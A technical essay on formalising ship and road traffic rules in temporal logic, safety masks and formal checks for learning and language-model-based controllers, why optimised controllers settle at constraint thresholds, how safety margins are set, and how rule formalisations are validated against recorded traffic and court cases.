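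As printed, the definitions also leave a gap. A meeting is head-on only if the other ship is within 5 degrees of the bow and its heading is within 5 degrees of directly opposite. Suppose two equally fast ships are on a collision course and each sees the other 3 degrees off its bow. Their headings are then 6 degrees from opposite, so the meeting is not head-on. It isn't a crossing either, because crossings start at a bearing of 5 degrees. No encounter rule applies, so any action counts as compliant until the emergency rule takes over. Krasowski and Althoff prove that two types of encounter can never apply at once, but not that at least one always applies.

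Krasowski and Althoff turned "safe speed" into a maximum velocity of 9.5 m/s (18 knots), which they chose to match realistic speeds on the open sea. Their model of the ship cannot exceed this limit, so it always satisfies the rule, and they left the rule out of the rulebook that the mask enforces. None of the twelve factors in Rule 6 affects the limit, so the ship may travel at 18 knots even when fog reduces visibility to 200 metres.

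### The crossing rule, step by step

When another ship crosses from starboard, the controlled ship has to give way. With the parameters filled in, the formula for this duty is

G (persistent crossing ⇒ F[0, 130 s] (turned at least 20° to starboard) ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] (no longer on a collision course))

F means "at some time in the period" and G means "always". The 130 seconds are the reaction time plus one manoeuvre time, and the 200 seconds are the reaction time plus two manoeuvre times.

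A crossing exists when the ships are on course to collide or pass too close within 420 seconds, the other ship is between 5 and 112.5 degrees to starboard, and it is heading to the left as seen from the controlled ship. The crossing is persistent if it has only just begun and would last for the next 60 seconds if both ships kept their course and speed. Checking for persistence stops the rule from reacting to a ship that points the wrong way only briefly while turning.

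Suppose two ships travel at 6 m/s on paths that cross at right angles, and both are 2,520 metres from the crossing point. They are 3.6 km apart and would collide in 420 seconds, so the rule begins to apply. The controlled ship must have turned by 20 degrees within 130 seconds, which leaves 290 seconds before the predicted collision. It must be off the collision course within 200 seconds, which leaves 220. In this encounter, "in ample time" therefore means about four to five minutes before impact.

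Only a turn satisfies the formula. A ship that slowed down to let the other pass ahead would violate it, although Rule 8 allows and sometimes requires slowing down.

The formula applies to a whole manoeuvre, but a mask has to allow or block the next action. Krasowski and Althoff solve this with a search. When the ship has to give way, the program tries each sharp turn in the required direction, holding it for 40 seconds and then extending the path in 40-second steps, up to 200 seconds. It allows the turn if the ship never touches the other ship, enlarged by a safety margin, and the two are no longer on a collision course at the end. The turn must also reach 20 degrees within the first 40 seconds. The controller's two fastest turning rates, 0.012 and 0.018 radians per second, produce about 28 and 41 degrees in that time.

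The learned policy has no choice in two situations. The first is when the other ship must give way, and the mask allows only keeping course and speed. The second is an emergency, which begins when the other ship could hit this one within 180 seconds by any manoeuvre that the model allows. A hand-written controller then takes over and, depending on the ships' positions, steers behind the other ship, turns by 90 degrees or briefly accelerates.

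### The experiment

Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 of them and kept 30% for testing. They trained three types of agent. The first had only a penalty for collisions, the second also had a reward for following the COLREGs, and the third had that reward and the mask. They trained each type with ten random seeds, for three million steps per seed. They tested the agents on the held-out encounters and on 49 real ones from a month of ship-tracking data off the US coast, with the agent replacing one of the ships. They also tested the first two types with a mask added after training.

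| Agent | Goal reached, constructed | Collisions, constructed | Violations per episode, constructed | Goal reached, recorded | Collisions, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% |
| COLREGs reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% |
| Collision penalty, mask added later | 44.0% | 0 | 0 | 78.3% | 0 |
| COLREGs reward, mask added later | 47.6% | 0 | 0 | 82.4% | 0 |
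| Mask throughout training | 86.3% | 0 | 0 | 78.2% | 0 |

The reward for following the COLREGs achieved little. It cut violations by only 15% in the constructed encounters, and in the recorded encounters violations were slightly more frequent with the reward (0.82 per episode) than without it (0.75). A ship that should hold its course adds a violation for every ten seconds in which it fails to, while a missed give-way manoeuvre counts once, so 2.24 violations may come from a single encounter.

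Adding the mask after training nearly halved the share of constructed encounters in which the COLREGs-reward agent reached its goal. Krasowski and Althoff attribute this to the long detours the mask forces on the ship, because the agent had seldom or never practised finding its way back from them. The agent that trained with the mask had learned to do so, although it took 19% longer per episode than the agent with only the COLREGs reward.

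The recorded encounters were easier and give less reason to train with the mask. In them, the agent with the COLREGs reward and a mask added after training reached its goal slightly more often than the agent trained with the mask, though the difference was not statistically significant. A designer who expects mostly ordinary traffic might skip training with the mask, but a mask added afterward works worst in the dangerous encounters it is meant to handle.

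### What "provable" covers

The proof shows only that the controller complies with the formulas, so it would not reveal a mistake in translating the COLREGs into them. It also does not show that the controller avoids collisions. The COLREGs do not define what it means to minimise risk in an emergency, so Krasowski and Althoff had no specification to verify their emergency controller against. They observed no collisions in about 6,000 constructed test runs. If those runs were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to one collision in 2,000 encounters.

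The proof also assumes open sea without fixed obstacles or traffic lanes, and only one other ship, whose position and speed the controller knows exactly. Near a threshold, a small sensor error can lead to the wrong manoeuvre. If the other ship is 5.5 degrees to port and the sensor reads 4.5, the controller may turn to starboard when the formula requires it to hold its course. *Staying on Spec* (2026) addresses part of this problem by monitoring the same kind of two-ship rules under uncertainty. The emergency check also assumes that the other ship never exceeds 10 m/s (19 knots), but many ferries go faster.

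Krasowski and Althoff tuned the parameters by hand so that a ship could satisfy all the formulas. For instance, the program has to detect an encounter early enough for the ship to finish giving way before the emergency rule interrupts. This is sensible engineering, but it has nothing to do with whether an officer on the other ship would notice the turn. They suggest that automated provers could check whether a set of parameters can always be satisfied, which would replace the hand tuning but would not show what other officers notice. Other researchers have already reused the formulas. For example, *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) trains agents on encounters that a search selected because they lead to violations.

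### Filtering the proposals of a language model

The same kind of check works on a controller that never trained with it. In SanDRA, a program by Lin and colleagues, a large language model takes a written description of the traffic and ranks three manoeuvres, such as slowing down in the same lane. The program translates each manoeuvre into temporal logic and adds German rules on safe distance, needless braking and speed limits. It then calculates all the positions and speeds the car could reach over the next few seconds while obeying the combined formula. If the car has no allowed position and speed at some moment, the program rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows an emergency plan. Because the check comes after the model's choice, this is closer to replacing unsafe actions than to masking them.

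Lin and colleagues also tried writing the traffic rules into the language model's instructions. This made the model's first choice only slightly more likely to be safe, so they relied on the formal check to enforce the rules. The table compares SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving program that also uses a language model, on a simulated four-lane motorway with dense traffic. Both SanDRA versions allow for every movement the other vehicles could make under the model of their motion. Each run had 30 steps, and the distances include only runs without a collision.

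| Controller | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or violation | Steps spent on emergency action | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | – | 94.8 m |
| SanDRA, collision check only | 100% | 14.1 | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
| SanDRA, with traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

Even with the traffic rules in the check, the car broke at least one of them in about nine steps out of 30. Most runs began with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead, so at first it had no legal manoeuvre and had to brake hard. Krasowski and Althoff avoided this problem by assuming that no encounter rule applies when a voyage begins. A similar assumption wouldn't hold for a real car, because another driver may cut in at any time. Enforcing the rules also shortened the distance travelled by 21% compared with checking for collisions alone.

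The language model, GPT-4o, took an average of 5.6 seconds per decision. A car at 100 km/h travels 154 metres in that time. The safety check took 0.03 seconds, and a small language model running on a local computer answered in 0.7 seconds. Checking all twelve possible manoeuvres without a language model was also faster than waiting for one to answer. A language model is therefore useful mainly for choosing among the manoeuvres that pass the safety check, for example when a passenger asks for cautious driving.

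### Conflicting duties among several ships

With three ships, a mask may block every action. If one ship is overtaking the controlled ship while another crosses from starboard, the controlled ship must hold its course for the first and turn for the second. The COLREGs define these duties for pairs of ships and do not rank them, so Krasowski and Althoff considered only two ships. The problem is more pressing now that the IMO's code for autonomous ships, adopted in 2026, requires them to follow the COLREGs.

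Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, propose ranking the duties instead of enforcing all of them. They reuse Krasowski and Althoff's give-way and hold-course formulas and measure violations by robustness, capped at zero so that a ship gains nothing by doing more than a duty requires. Avoiding a collision ranks above both duties, in line with Rule 2. Neither duty ranks above the other, because the COLREGs give no order between them. One path beats another only if, for every duty it serves worse, it serves some higher-ranked duty better. A weighted sum of penalties could instead let a large enough gain on a minor duty make up for a worse collision.

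Each ship selects a complete path from a fixed list, and the program, which does not learn, searches for combinations in which no ship could do better by changing only its own path. In seven simulated encounters, each with two to four ships, the ships never collided but broke 13 duties in total. In one encounter, three ships approached each other in a triangle, so each had to give way to one neighbour and hold its course for the other. All three turned to starboard, which broke the duty to hold course.

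Lercher and colleagues then audited each violation. They call a violation forced if every path that served the duty better would have served another duty worse, and that other duty ranks higher or is unranked relative to the first. All 13 violations were forced. But when two duties are unranked, the test excuses breaking either one for the sake of the other, so a ship that fails to give way in order to hold its course is excused as readily as one that does the opposite. The result also depends on which paths the audit considers. In the triangle, each ship had only two alternative paths that kept its duty to hold course, and both made it give way less well. A longer list might include a path that serves both duties better.

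A regulator could remove some of these excuses by ranking more duties. Lercher and colleagues prove that adding a priority can only remove combinations of paths from the acceptable set. They tested this on a triangle with one fishing vessel by extending Rule 18, which sets which types of vessel must keep out of the way of others, to rank conflicting duties. The acceptable combinations fell from 92 to 50, and in all 42 that were ruled out, a power-driven ship had failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

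The largest encounter, with four ships, had 164,934 combinations of paths, and this count grows exponentially with the number of ships. The ships also have to exchange proposals and commit to a complete path before the encounter begins, which a fishing vessel with a human crew is unlikely to do.

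## Why optimised controllers settle at the threshold, and how margins are set

Under a rule such as "keep a gap of at least D", a controller that optimises its reward will choose whichever permitted gap gives the most reward. In traffic, shorter gaps usually give more, because other drivers cut into long ones and force the car to slow down. The controller will therefore tend to drive exactly at D, even if whoever chose D meant it as a bare minimum.

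### Why the constraint binds

Let J(d) be the cost of driving with a gap of d metres, and suppose that it rises with the gap. The controller has to solve

minimise J(d) subject to d ≥ D

The standard method attaches a multiplier μ, which can't be negative, to the constraint. At the best gap, two conditions hold:

J′(d) = μ

μ·(d − D) = 0

J′ is the slope of J, the increase in J per extra metre of gap. Since J rises with the gap, J′ is positive, and so is μ. The second condition, complementary slackness, then requires d = D, which means the constraint "binds". Its multiplier equals J′(D), which is roughly how much J would fall if D were one metre smaller.

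The constraint binds only if the reward favours a gap smaller than the limit. If passengers disliked being closer than 80 metres and the reward reflected this, the best gap would be 80 metres, and a limit of 63.3 metres would have no effect.

The result also holds for controllers that learn a whole policy under a limit on average cost, where the cost might be the number of violations per journey. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, the best permitted policy has an average cost exactly at the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, a cautious policy has an average cost of 20, and a reckless policy has an average cost of 60 but earns a higher reward. Using the reckless policy on one journey in eight and the cautious policy on the rest gives an average cost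 of exactly 25 and a higher reward than the cautious policy alone, so the cautious policy is not the best permitted one.

Human drivers do not cluster at a limit like this, because they can't measure a gap to the metre and they differ in how cautious they are. In the Chinese motorway recordings, for example, most drivers crossed the line in well under the six seconds that Yu and colleagues set as the limit. A controller with the same limit and something to gain from straddling the line would take the full six seconds every time, crossing as slowly as the slowest 1% of drivers without ever breaking the rule.

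### When breaking the rule pays

If a fixed penalty replaces the constraint, the controller compares that penalty with the benefit of driving closer. Suppose the controller loses one point for each metre of gap, D is 63.3 metres, and, for other reasons, the car never goes closer than 20 metres. Closing the gap from 63.3 to 20 metres saves 43.3 points. If the penalty for driving closer than D is 50 points, the controller stays at 63.3 metres. If the penalty is 30 points, the controller drives at 20 metres, because each metre closer saves another point while the penalty stays the same.

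A penalty that is high enough in ordinary traffic can be too low in other conditions. If heavy traffic raises the value of a metre to 1.2 points, closing up saves the controller 52 points, so the 50-point penalty no longer deters it. This is one way a controller can learn to break a rule even though its reward penalises doing so, as happened with the ship trained only with a reward for following the COLREGs.

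Penalising each metre short of the required distance avoids the sudden drop to 20 metres. The penalty per metre must exceed J′(D), the multiplier from the constrained problem, which here is one point per metre. Designers rarely know this value in advance, so many programs estimate it during training.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain why the learned multiplier steers a policy towards the limit. The usual update is

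new multiplier = old multiplier + α × (measured cost − limit)

where α sets the step size. Unless the multiplier reaches zero, the process can settle only where the cost equals the limit. Engineers would recognise this as an integral controller, the part of a thermostat or cruise control that keeps correcting until the error is gone, with the legal limit as its target. It reacts late, which is why the cost oscillates around the limit. Zhang and colleagues reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% by moving the target smoothly from the policy's initial cost to the limit and by estimating disturbances as they occurred. The target still ends at the limit.

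### Experiments with learning controllers

Fan and colleagues designed an algorithm to keep a policy's cost close to the limit, pushing the cost up when it is below the limit and down when it is above. They tested it on a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals among hazards, and measured how far the average cost was from the limit, counting a smaller distance as better. Their algorithm stayed closest to the limit and earned the highest reward, while the two older algorithms settled well inside the limit.

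This result comes from a single task, but it suggests that some controllers keep a margin only because their training is imperfect. Nobody chose that margin, and a better algorithm would remove it.

Other algorithms exceed the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on a version of the same task, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost over all of them and over the worst ten.

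| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only the last algorithm met the limit on average, but it earned little reward, and its worst episodes still reached more than five times the limit. Across all three navigation tasks, the worst 10% of episodes reached between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

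An average limit permits this, since many good episodes can offset a few very bad ones. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the long-run average cost of its policies stays within the limit, but notes that the proof does not bound how many episodes exceed it. A single failure to keep a safe distance can kill somebody, so the designer needs a limit that applies at each moment.

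### Calculating a margin

A limit that applies at each moment needs a margin, because no controller holds a gap exactly. For two cars at 130 km/h, the braking formula with cautious values gives a minimum gap of 63.3 metres. If the actual gap is normally distributed around the controller's target with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, a controller that aims at 63.3 metres is too close half the time.

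To be too close only 1% of the time, the controller has to aim 2.33 standard deviations, or 3.5 metres, further back. For 0.1%, the margin is 3.09 standard deviations, or 4.6 metres. The table also shows the effect of halving the error.

| Target gap | Time below 63.3 m, error of 1.5 m | Time below 63.3 m, error of 0.75 m |
|---|---|---|
| 63.3 m | 50% | 50% |
| 65.0 m | 13% | 1% |
| 66.8 m | 1% | under 0.001% |
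| 67.9 m | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

If the error is halved, the car can drive 1.7 metres closer and still fall below the limit 1% of the time. A manufacturer that fits a better radar can therefore use the improvement for safety, by keeping the target at 66.8 metres, or for traffic flow, by reducing the target to 65.0 metres. An optimiser with a fixed violation rate always reduces the target. Some of the safety benefit remains, because violations then fall half as far below the limit on average.

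Even a violation rate of 1% can make a violation likely over a long drive. If the error changes independently every ten seconds, an hour of following another car contains 360 chances to be too close, and the probability of at least one violation is 97%. The 4.6-metre margin lowers that probability to 30%, and a margin of about 6 metres lowers it to 1% for the whole hour.

The normal distribution is also an assumption, and real errors often include more extreme values than it predicts. Cantelli's inequality gives a margin that works for any distribution with the same average and standard deviation. For a 1% rate, that margin is 14.9 metres instead of 3.5. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) reports that margins of this type keep controllers too far from the limit, and proposes multiplying them by a tuned factor between 0 and 1. The smaller margin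 recovers performance, but the inequality no longer guarantees the chosen rate, so the designer has to test whether the controller meets it.

### Back-off in process control

Chemical engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a plant often earns most when it runs at the maximum pressure, temperature or flow its equipment allows. They call the margin "back-off". In *Plantwide Control*, Skogestad (2011) defines it as the difference between the constraint and the setpoint, the value the controller aims for. In his example, a driver in a hurry on a road with a limit of 80 km/h might set the cruise control to 75 km/h, a back-off of 5 km/h, to allow for errors in measuring and holding the speed.

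He also gives its price:

loss = λ × back-off

where λ is the constraint's multiplier. In the car example, where a metre costs one point, a margin of 3.5 metres costs 3.5 points for as long as the car follows another.

According to Skogestad, the back-off for a limit on the average has to cover only the sensor's constant error, but for a limit that applies at all times it must also cover the variation that the controller fails to remove. If the radar read 2 metres too long, the 3.5-metre margin would therefore have to increase to 5.5 metres. Without the extra 2 metres, the car would be too close 16% of the time instead of 1%, and its own records would not show it.

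Under Skogestad's "squeeze and shift rule", engineers improve control to squeeze the variation, then shift the setpoint closer to the limit. In a chemical plant this shift is the purpose of better control, since he counts any back-off from the limit as a loss that the operator can never recover.

Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, shows how a limit becomes the normal state. In a cow barn, a fan runs at half speed while the air is good. When there are too many cows, a controller speeds up the fan just enough to hold carbon dioxide at 1,000 parts per million, the highest level that keeps the cows happy. On crowded days, the cows therefore breathe the worst air the designer considered acceptable.

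### A minimum that becomes the normal gap

The same happens with a minimum safe distance. Rule-makers can expect many human drivers to leave a larger gap, so an error in the minimum affects only some of them, but it affects every car if the minimum becomes every car's target.

Suppose the lead car can brake at 9 m/s² instead of the 8 that the designer assumed. The required gap rises from 63.3 to 72.3 metres. A following car that aims for a gap of 66.8 metres and takes a full second to react would then hit the stationary lead car at about 29 km/h. The 3.5-metre margin was meant to cover errors in holding the gap, and it is too small to cover this error in the lead car's assumed braking.

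Every car in a fleet running the same software makes the same mistake. If human drivers' gaps were spread evenly between 40 and 100 metres and the true requirement were 63.3 metres, 39% of the drivers would be too close, compared with 1% of the fleet. If the requirement were 72.3 metres, 54% of the drivers and practically the entire fleet would be too close. The fleet is much safer than the drivers as long as the designer's assumptions are right, but one wrong assumption can make nearly all its cars unsafe at once.

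Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes a slower movement towards the limit in human organisations. Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both keep trying small variations, and the ones that save money or effort persist. He expects behaviour to migrate steadily towards the boundary of acceptable performance, and an accident to follow if somebody crosses it and can't go back.

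Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the shipping company tried to cut costs at different times, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. Having several safeguards can make this worse, because breaking one has no visible effect while the others hold. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. Since the simulation follows Rasmussen's theory, it shows that the theory is consistent, but not how often real organisations behave this way.

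An optimised controller reaches the limit during training, not over years as Rasmussen's workers did, and a mask can stop it from going further. But D itself can still drift slowly. After a year without a crash, a manufacturer has a commercial reason to shorten the minimum or trim the margin, even though the absence of crashes may only mean that few lead cars braked as hard as they could.

### Remedies and their costs

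A fixed margin is the simplest remedy, and an inspector can easily check it. But it stays the same in all conditions, so it wastes road space when the sensors work well and may be too small in heavy rain.

In learning controllers, the equivalent is to train for a stricter limit than the real one. Tetteh and Fleming tried this on simulated running robots by limiting the number of moments above a set speed. With a training target of 10 such moments instead of 25, one algorithm had none even in the worst 10% of a two-legged robot's episodes. A second algorithm failed on that robot at every target they tried, but worked on a one-legged robot with a target of 5. They trained each version only once, so luck may have played a part.

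Stricter limits did not help the robot driving among many hazards. In 38 training runs, Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of strengthening the constraint. As the constraint became stronger, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst episodes still went far over the safety limit. They suggest that tail risk is controllable only if episodes that are both safe and successful occur often enough for the policy to repeat them. A margin therefore can't make up for the lack of a reliable way to do the task safely.

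Training itself can require a stricter limit. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) found in a small control problem that the limit has to be stricter the more a designer adds regularisation, an extra term that steadies the learning.

A chance constraint sets the acceptable probability of a violation and lets the program calculate the margin, or back-off. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, did this for a simulated reactor in which microbes make a food colouring. They first trained a policy with no back-offs, measured how widely the results varied over 1,000 simulated runs, and estimated the back-offs from that variation. They then scaled the back-offs, retraining the policy each time, to find the smallest ones that gave 99% confidence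 of meeting every limit in at least 99% of runs.

Back-off reduced the share of runs that broke a limit from almost half to none, and lowered the final concentration of the product from 0.167 to 0.163, a loss of about 2%. That loss is small, but it depends on the simulated disturbances being the right size. Showing 99% reliability with 99% confidence is also demanding, since no more than two of the 1,000 runs may fail.

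A chance constraint also creates a new threshold. The search finds the smallest sufficient back-off, which pushes the violation rate up, so the rate should end up close to the permitted 1%.

A designer can reward the controller for robustness, the distance by which the car exceeds the minimum, D. If the bonus is the same for every extra metre, it either has no effect or makes the car drop back as far as it can. For example, if each extra metre carries a penalty of 1 point, the car still drives at D with a bonus of 0.9 points per metre, but drops back as far as it can with a bonus of 1.1. The designer can stop the larger bonus at 10 metres, but the car then settles 10 metres behind D, which is the same as setting a fixed margin.

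A penalty that rises gradually before the threshold gives a more stable result. Suppose the penalty begins at 73.3 metres, 10 metres outside D, and its slope increases by 0.2 points per metre for every metre the car moves closer. If a metre is worth one point, the car settles where the slope reaches one point per metre, at 68.3 metres. But if heavy traffic doubles the value of a metre, the car settles at D, 63.3 metres, with no margin. The same kind of pressure that Rasmussen describes can therefore remove the margin, so the penalty needs a firm constraint as a backup.

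The gradual penalty also has to stay fixed. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) describes a learned penalty whose slope starts to rise before the limit and equals the ordinary multiplier at the limit. This can smooth the policy's approach, but the policy can still settle at the limit as long as the multiplier keeps adjusting to it.

Randomising the minimum gap can keep identical cars from all sharing the same error. If each car draws its own minimum between 63.3 and 83.3 metres, and the true requirement is 72.3, about 55% of the fleet has a sufficient minimum. This adds an average of 10 metres per car to the 63.3-metre minimum, and the manufacturer would have to explain to the victim of a crash why that car drew a short gap. Giving every car a minimum of 73.3 metres adds no more distance on average and would protect nearly all of them in this example if they held the gap well, so randomising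 helps only against errors too large for any practical margin to cover.

Situation-dependent thresholds add distance where it is useful, such as on wet roads or when the radar is performing badly. But they require more measurements and parameters, each of which can be wrong, and the controller still settles at whichever threshold applies. It may also learn to get into situations where the threshold is lower. For example, if the minimum distance is shorter behind vehicles with weak brakes, the controller may change lanes to get behind one.

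### Detecting a binding threshold

The clearest sign that a threshold is binding is a spike in the recorded gaps just inside the limit. With an error of 1.5 metres and a target of 66.8 metres, about 26% of the readings fall within half a metre of the target. If the gaps were spread evenly from 40 to 100 metres, any one-metre band would contain less than 2% of them. The distance between the spike and the limit shows how large a margin the controller keeps.

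If the threshold changes with speed or weather, the recorded gaps spread out and can hide the spike. An analyst should then plot each gap minus the threshold that applied at the time. The measurements should come from a separate instrument where possible, because a radar that reads 2 metres too long shifts the spike in the car's own log by the same amount.

A simulator allows a more direct test, in which the analyst raises D by 5 metres and runs the same traffic again. If the average gap also grows by 5 metres, the constraint was binding. If the gap hardly changes, something else was setting it. For a controller trained with a learned multiplier, a multiplier that is still well above zero at the end of training also suggests that the constraint was binding.

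When the limit applies to average cost, individual journeys may show no spike, and the only sign may be an average close to the limit. Fan and colleagues report the distance from the limit as a measure of success, but here it works as a warning sign. An analyst should read it together with the average of the worst 10% of journeys, since an average well within the limit can hide very bad journeys.

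### Thresholds that are meant to be used

A controller that settles at the threshold isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. If 63.3 metres is safe, a car at that distance is safe, and a regulator who wants 70 metres can require that instead. Extra margins also take up road space that others could use and encourage other drivers to cut in. Each cut-in briefly leaves a gap much shorter than the one the margin was meant to protect.

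Rasmussen expected more from making boundaries visible and letting people practise near them than from larger margins, because he thought people would adapt to the extra room and use it up. He argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. A controller that measures its gap many times a second is better equipped than most people to work close to a boundary.

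This argument depends on how the threshold was set. The 63.3 metres allows for a one-second reaction. A controller that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs only 38.0 metres under the same braking assumptions, so it can stay at 63.3 metres with 25 metres to spare. That reserve lasts only until somebody notices that the controller reacts quickly and lowers D to 38.0 metres. The six-second limit for lane changes has no such reserve. It is at the extreme of what human drivers do, and nobody has shown that traffic would still flow safely if every car took six seconds.

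## Testing a formal rule against the words it came from

Maierhofer and colleagues also formalised the German rule against impeding traffic by driving too slowly. In their version, a car with no slow vehicle ahead should drive at its maximum permitted speed or the speed recommended for the road. The formula leaves out traffic behind the car, so a car driving slowly on an empty motorway violates it while impeding nobody. Proving that a controller always satisfies the formula would not reveal this mistake.

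Engineers verify a controller by checking whether it satisfies the formula, and validate the formula by checking whether it means the same as the rule. Most formal work on traffic rules, including Krasowski and Althoff's proof for their container ship, is verification. Validation needs evidence from outside the formula, such as recorded traffic, expert opinion, court decisions and encounters with other controllers.

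### Running the formula over recorded traffic

A designer can apply a formula to journeys by human operators and see which ones it classes as violations. Krasowski and Althoff did this in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* (2021), using ship-tracking data from January 2019 for three areas of open sea off the US coast. They selected 1,298 moving ships whose tracks came within about 2 km of another ship's in a ten-minute period, and checked each against six formulas covering safe distance, safe speed, giving way in three types of encounter, and holding course.

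For most formulas, 98% to 100% of the ships complied. On average, 98% complied with all six, so about 26 ships broke at least one. Krasowski and Althoff had expected a high rate because ships on the open sea have plenty of room.

The result is weaker evidence for the formulas than it seems. The safe-speed formula accepts any speed from 0 to 20 m/s (39 knots), a typical engine limit, so hardly any ship could fail it. In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues later proposed a maximum speed that falls in poor visibility, in dense traffic and near the shore, although the tester still has to choose how to weight each factor.

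The formulas for giving way have a different weakness. They require a turn only if the ship is in a certain type of encounter, so a ship that never enters one satisfies them automatically. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. If only one ship in ten had duties in an encounter, and every violation came from those ships, an overall violation rate of 2% would mean that one in five of them broke a rule. Testers should therefore also report the rate among the ships that had a duty.

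Rates alone also can't show whether the formula flagged the right ships. An experienced officer could review the 26 tracks and judge which ships broke a rule. Some may have agreed a manoeuvre by radio, or avoided a sailing boat that doesn't appear in the data. The officer should also check a random sample of the ships the formula didn't flag, because a formula that is too lenient will miss violations among them. Even if the officer found no violations in a sample of 100, as many as 3% of the unflagged ships could still have broken a rule.

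Trying a formula on a few obvious cases can expose simple errors. Krasowski and Althoff call a collision "possible" when the ships could meet within a set time. But the inequality in their paper requires the relative speed to be *at most* the distance divided by that time, which is true when the ships would need at least that long to meet. A later paper from the same group has the inequality the right way round, so the error is probably a misprint. Applying the printed formula to two ships about to collide would reveal the error, which a lawyer checking only the plain-language rule would miss.

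Experts may disagree with each other too. *AutoMT* (2025) describes a program that uses language models to extract rules from traffic codes and tests driving systems against them. Experts compared the extracted rules with the law and approved about 94% of them for both Germany and California. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.94 for California but only 0.42 for Germany, perhaps because of unfamiliar road signs and ambiguous translations. The German approval rate is therefore less reliable. The participants also judged whether the car's motion was reasonable in each test. Where their judgement differed from the rule's result, the rule may have raised a false alarm or missed a violation.

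### Changing the numbers and replaying decided cases

If a small change to a parameter reverses many verdicts, its exact value needs a good reason. For example, a ship that has to give way must complete a 20-degree turn by a deadline. Krasowski and Althoff set this deadline at 120 seconds in 2021 and 130 seconds in 2024, and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* uses 135. A ship that completes the turn in 125 seconds breaks the 2021 version of the rule but obeys the other two. The difference matters little if few ships finish turning between 120 and 135 seconds, which a tester can check in the recordings.

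A formula can have a structural fault that changing its numbers won't reveal. In Krasowski and Althoff's 2024 rulebook, a ship that has been holding its course must give way if the other ship changes course and creates an encounter in which the first ship has that duty. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may breach Rule 13(d), under which a later change of bearing does not turn an overtaking ship into a crossing one. Suppose a fast ship overtaking another draws level on its starboard side, then turns left across its bow. The formulas may require the slower ship to give way, but Rule 13 keeps that duty with the faster ship until it is past and clear.

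Court decisions, unlike recordings, include a verdict from people with authority to interpret the rule. A tester can reconstruct the ships' tracks from the judgment, run the formula at each moment, and check whether it shows the same ship at fault as the court found. Cases about when a duty began, such as the *Ever Smart* collision, are especially useful for testing timing thresholds. Pedersen and colleagues plan to study known accidents when they adjust their parameters.

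The tester needs to set some cases aside and not use them to choose the thresholds. Courts mostly see collisions, so replaying cases is better at finding violations the formula misses than at finding false alarms. Some judgments also contain no usable verdict. The Montana Supreme Court, for example, struck down the state's speed law without deciding what speed would have been reasonable for Stanko.

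### Ships with different ideas of "too close"

A formula can pass all these tests and still fail when another controller uses a different formula. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023), a Swedish study, simulated ships that used different settings to avoid each other. Most ships ran AIM, a program from the marine technology company Wärtsilä that suggests manoeuvres to officers. The researchers set AIM to carry out its own suggestions, although Wärtsilä did not yet intend it for automatic use.

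AIM's two main settings are how long before the closest approach it acts and the safety domain, a roughly oval area around the ship that other ships should not enter. The domain extends furthest ahead of the ship, and further to starboard than to port.

Weber and colleagues first varied the time setting in a three-ship situation near the Danish island of Anholt. At 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes, AIM's suggested manoeuvres differed in type, not just in sharpness. They then kept the time at 12 minutes and varied the domains of two ships in open water. A container ship at 20 knots had to keep clear of a tanker at 14.5 knots, which had to hold its course and speed. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

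| Encounter | Container ship's domain ahead | Tanker's domain ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0.37 | 0.39 | container ship turns at 4.8 |
| Crossing | 1.0 | 1.0 | container ship turns at 5.4 |
| Crossing | 1.0 | 2.0 | container ship turns at 4.9, tanker also turns at 2.0 |
| Crossing, with container ship due to pass 0.5 ahead | 0.37 | 1.0 | both ships turn, container ship chases tanker |
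| Overtaking | 0.37 | 0.39 | tanker turns towards the container ship's side at 1.8 |
| Overtaking | 0.37 | 2.0 | both ships keep replanning and pass at close range |

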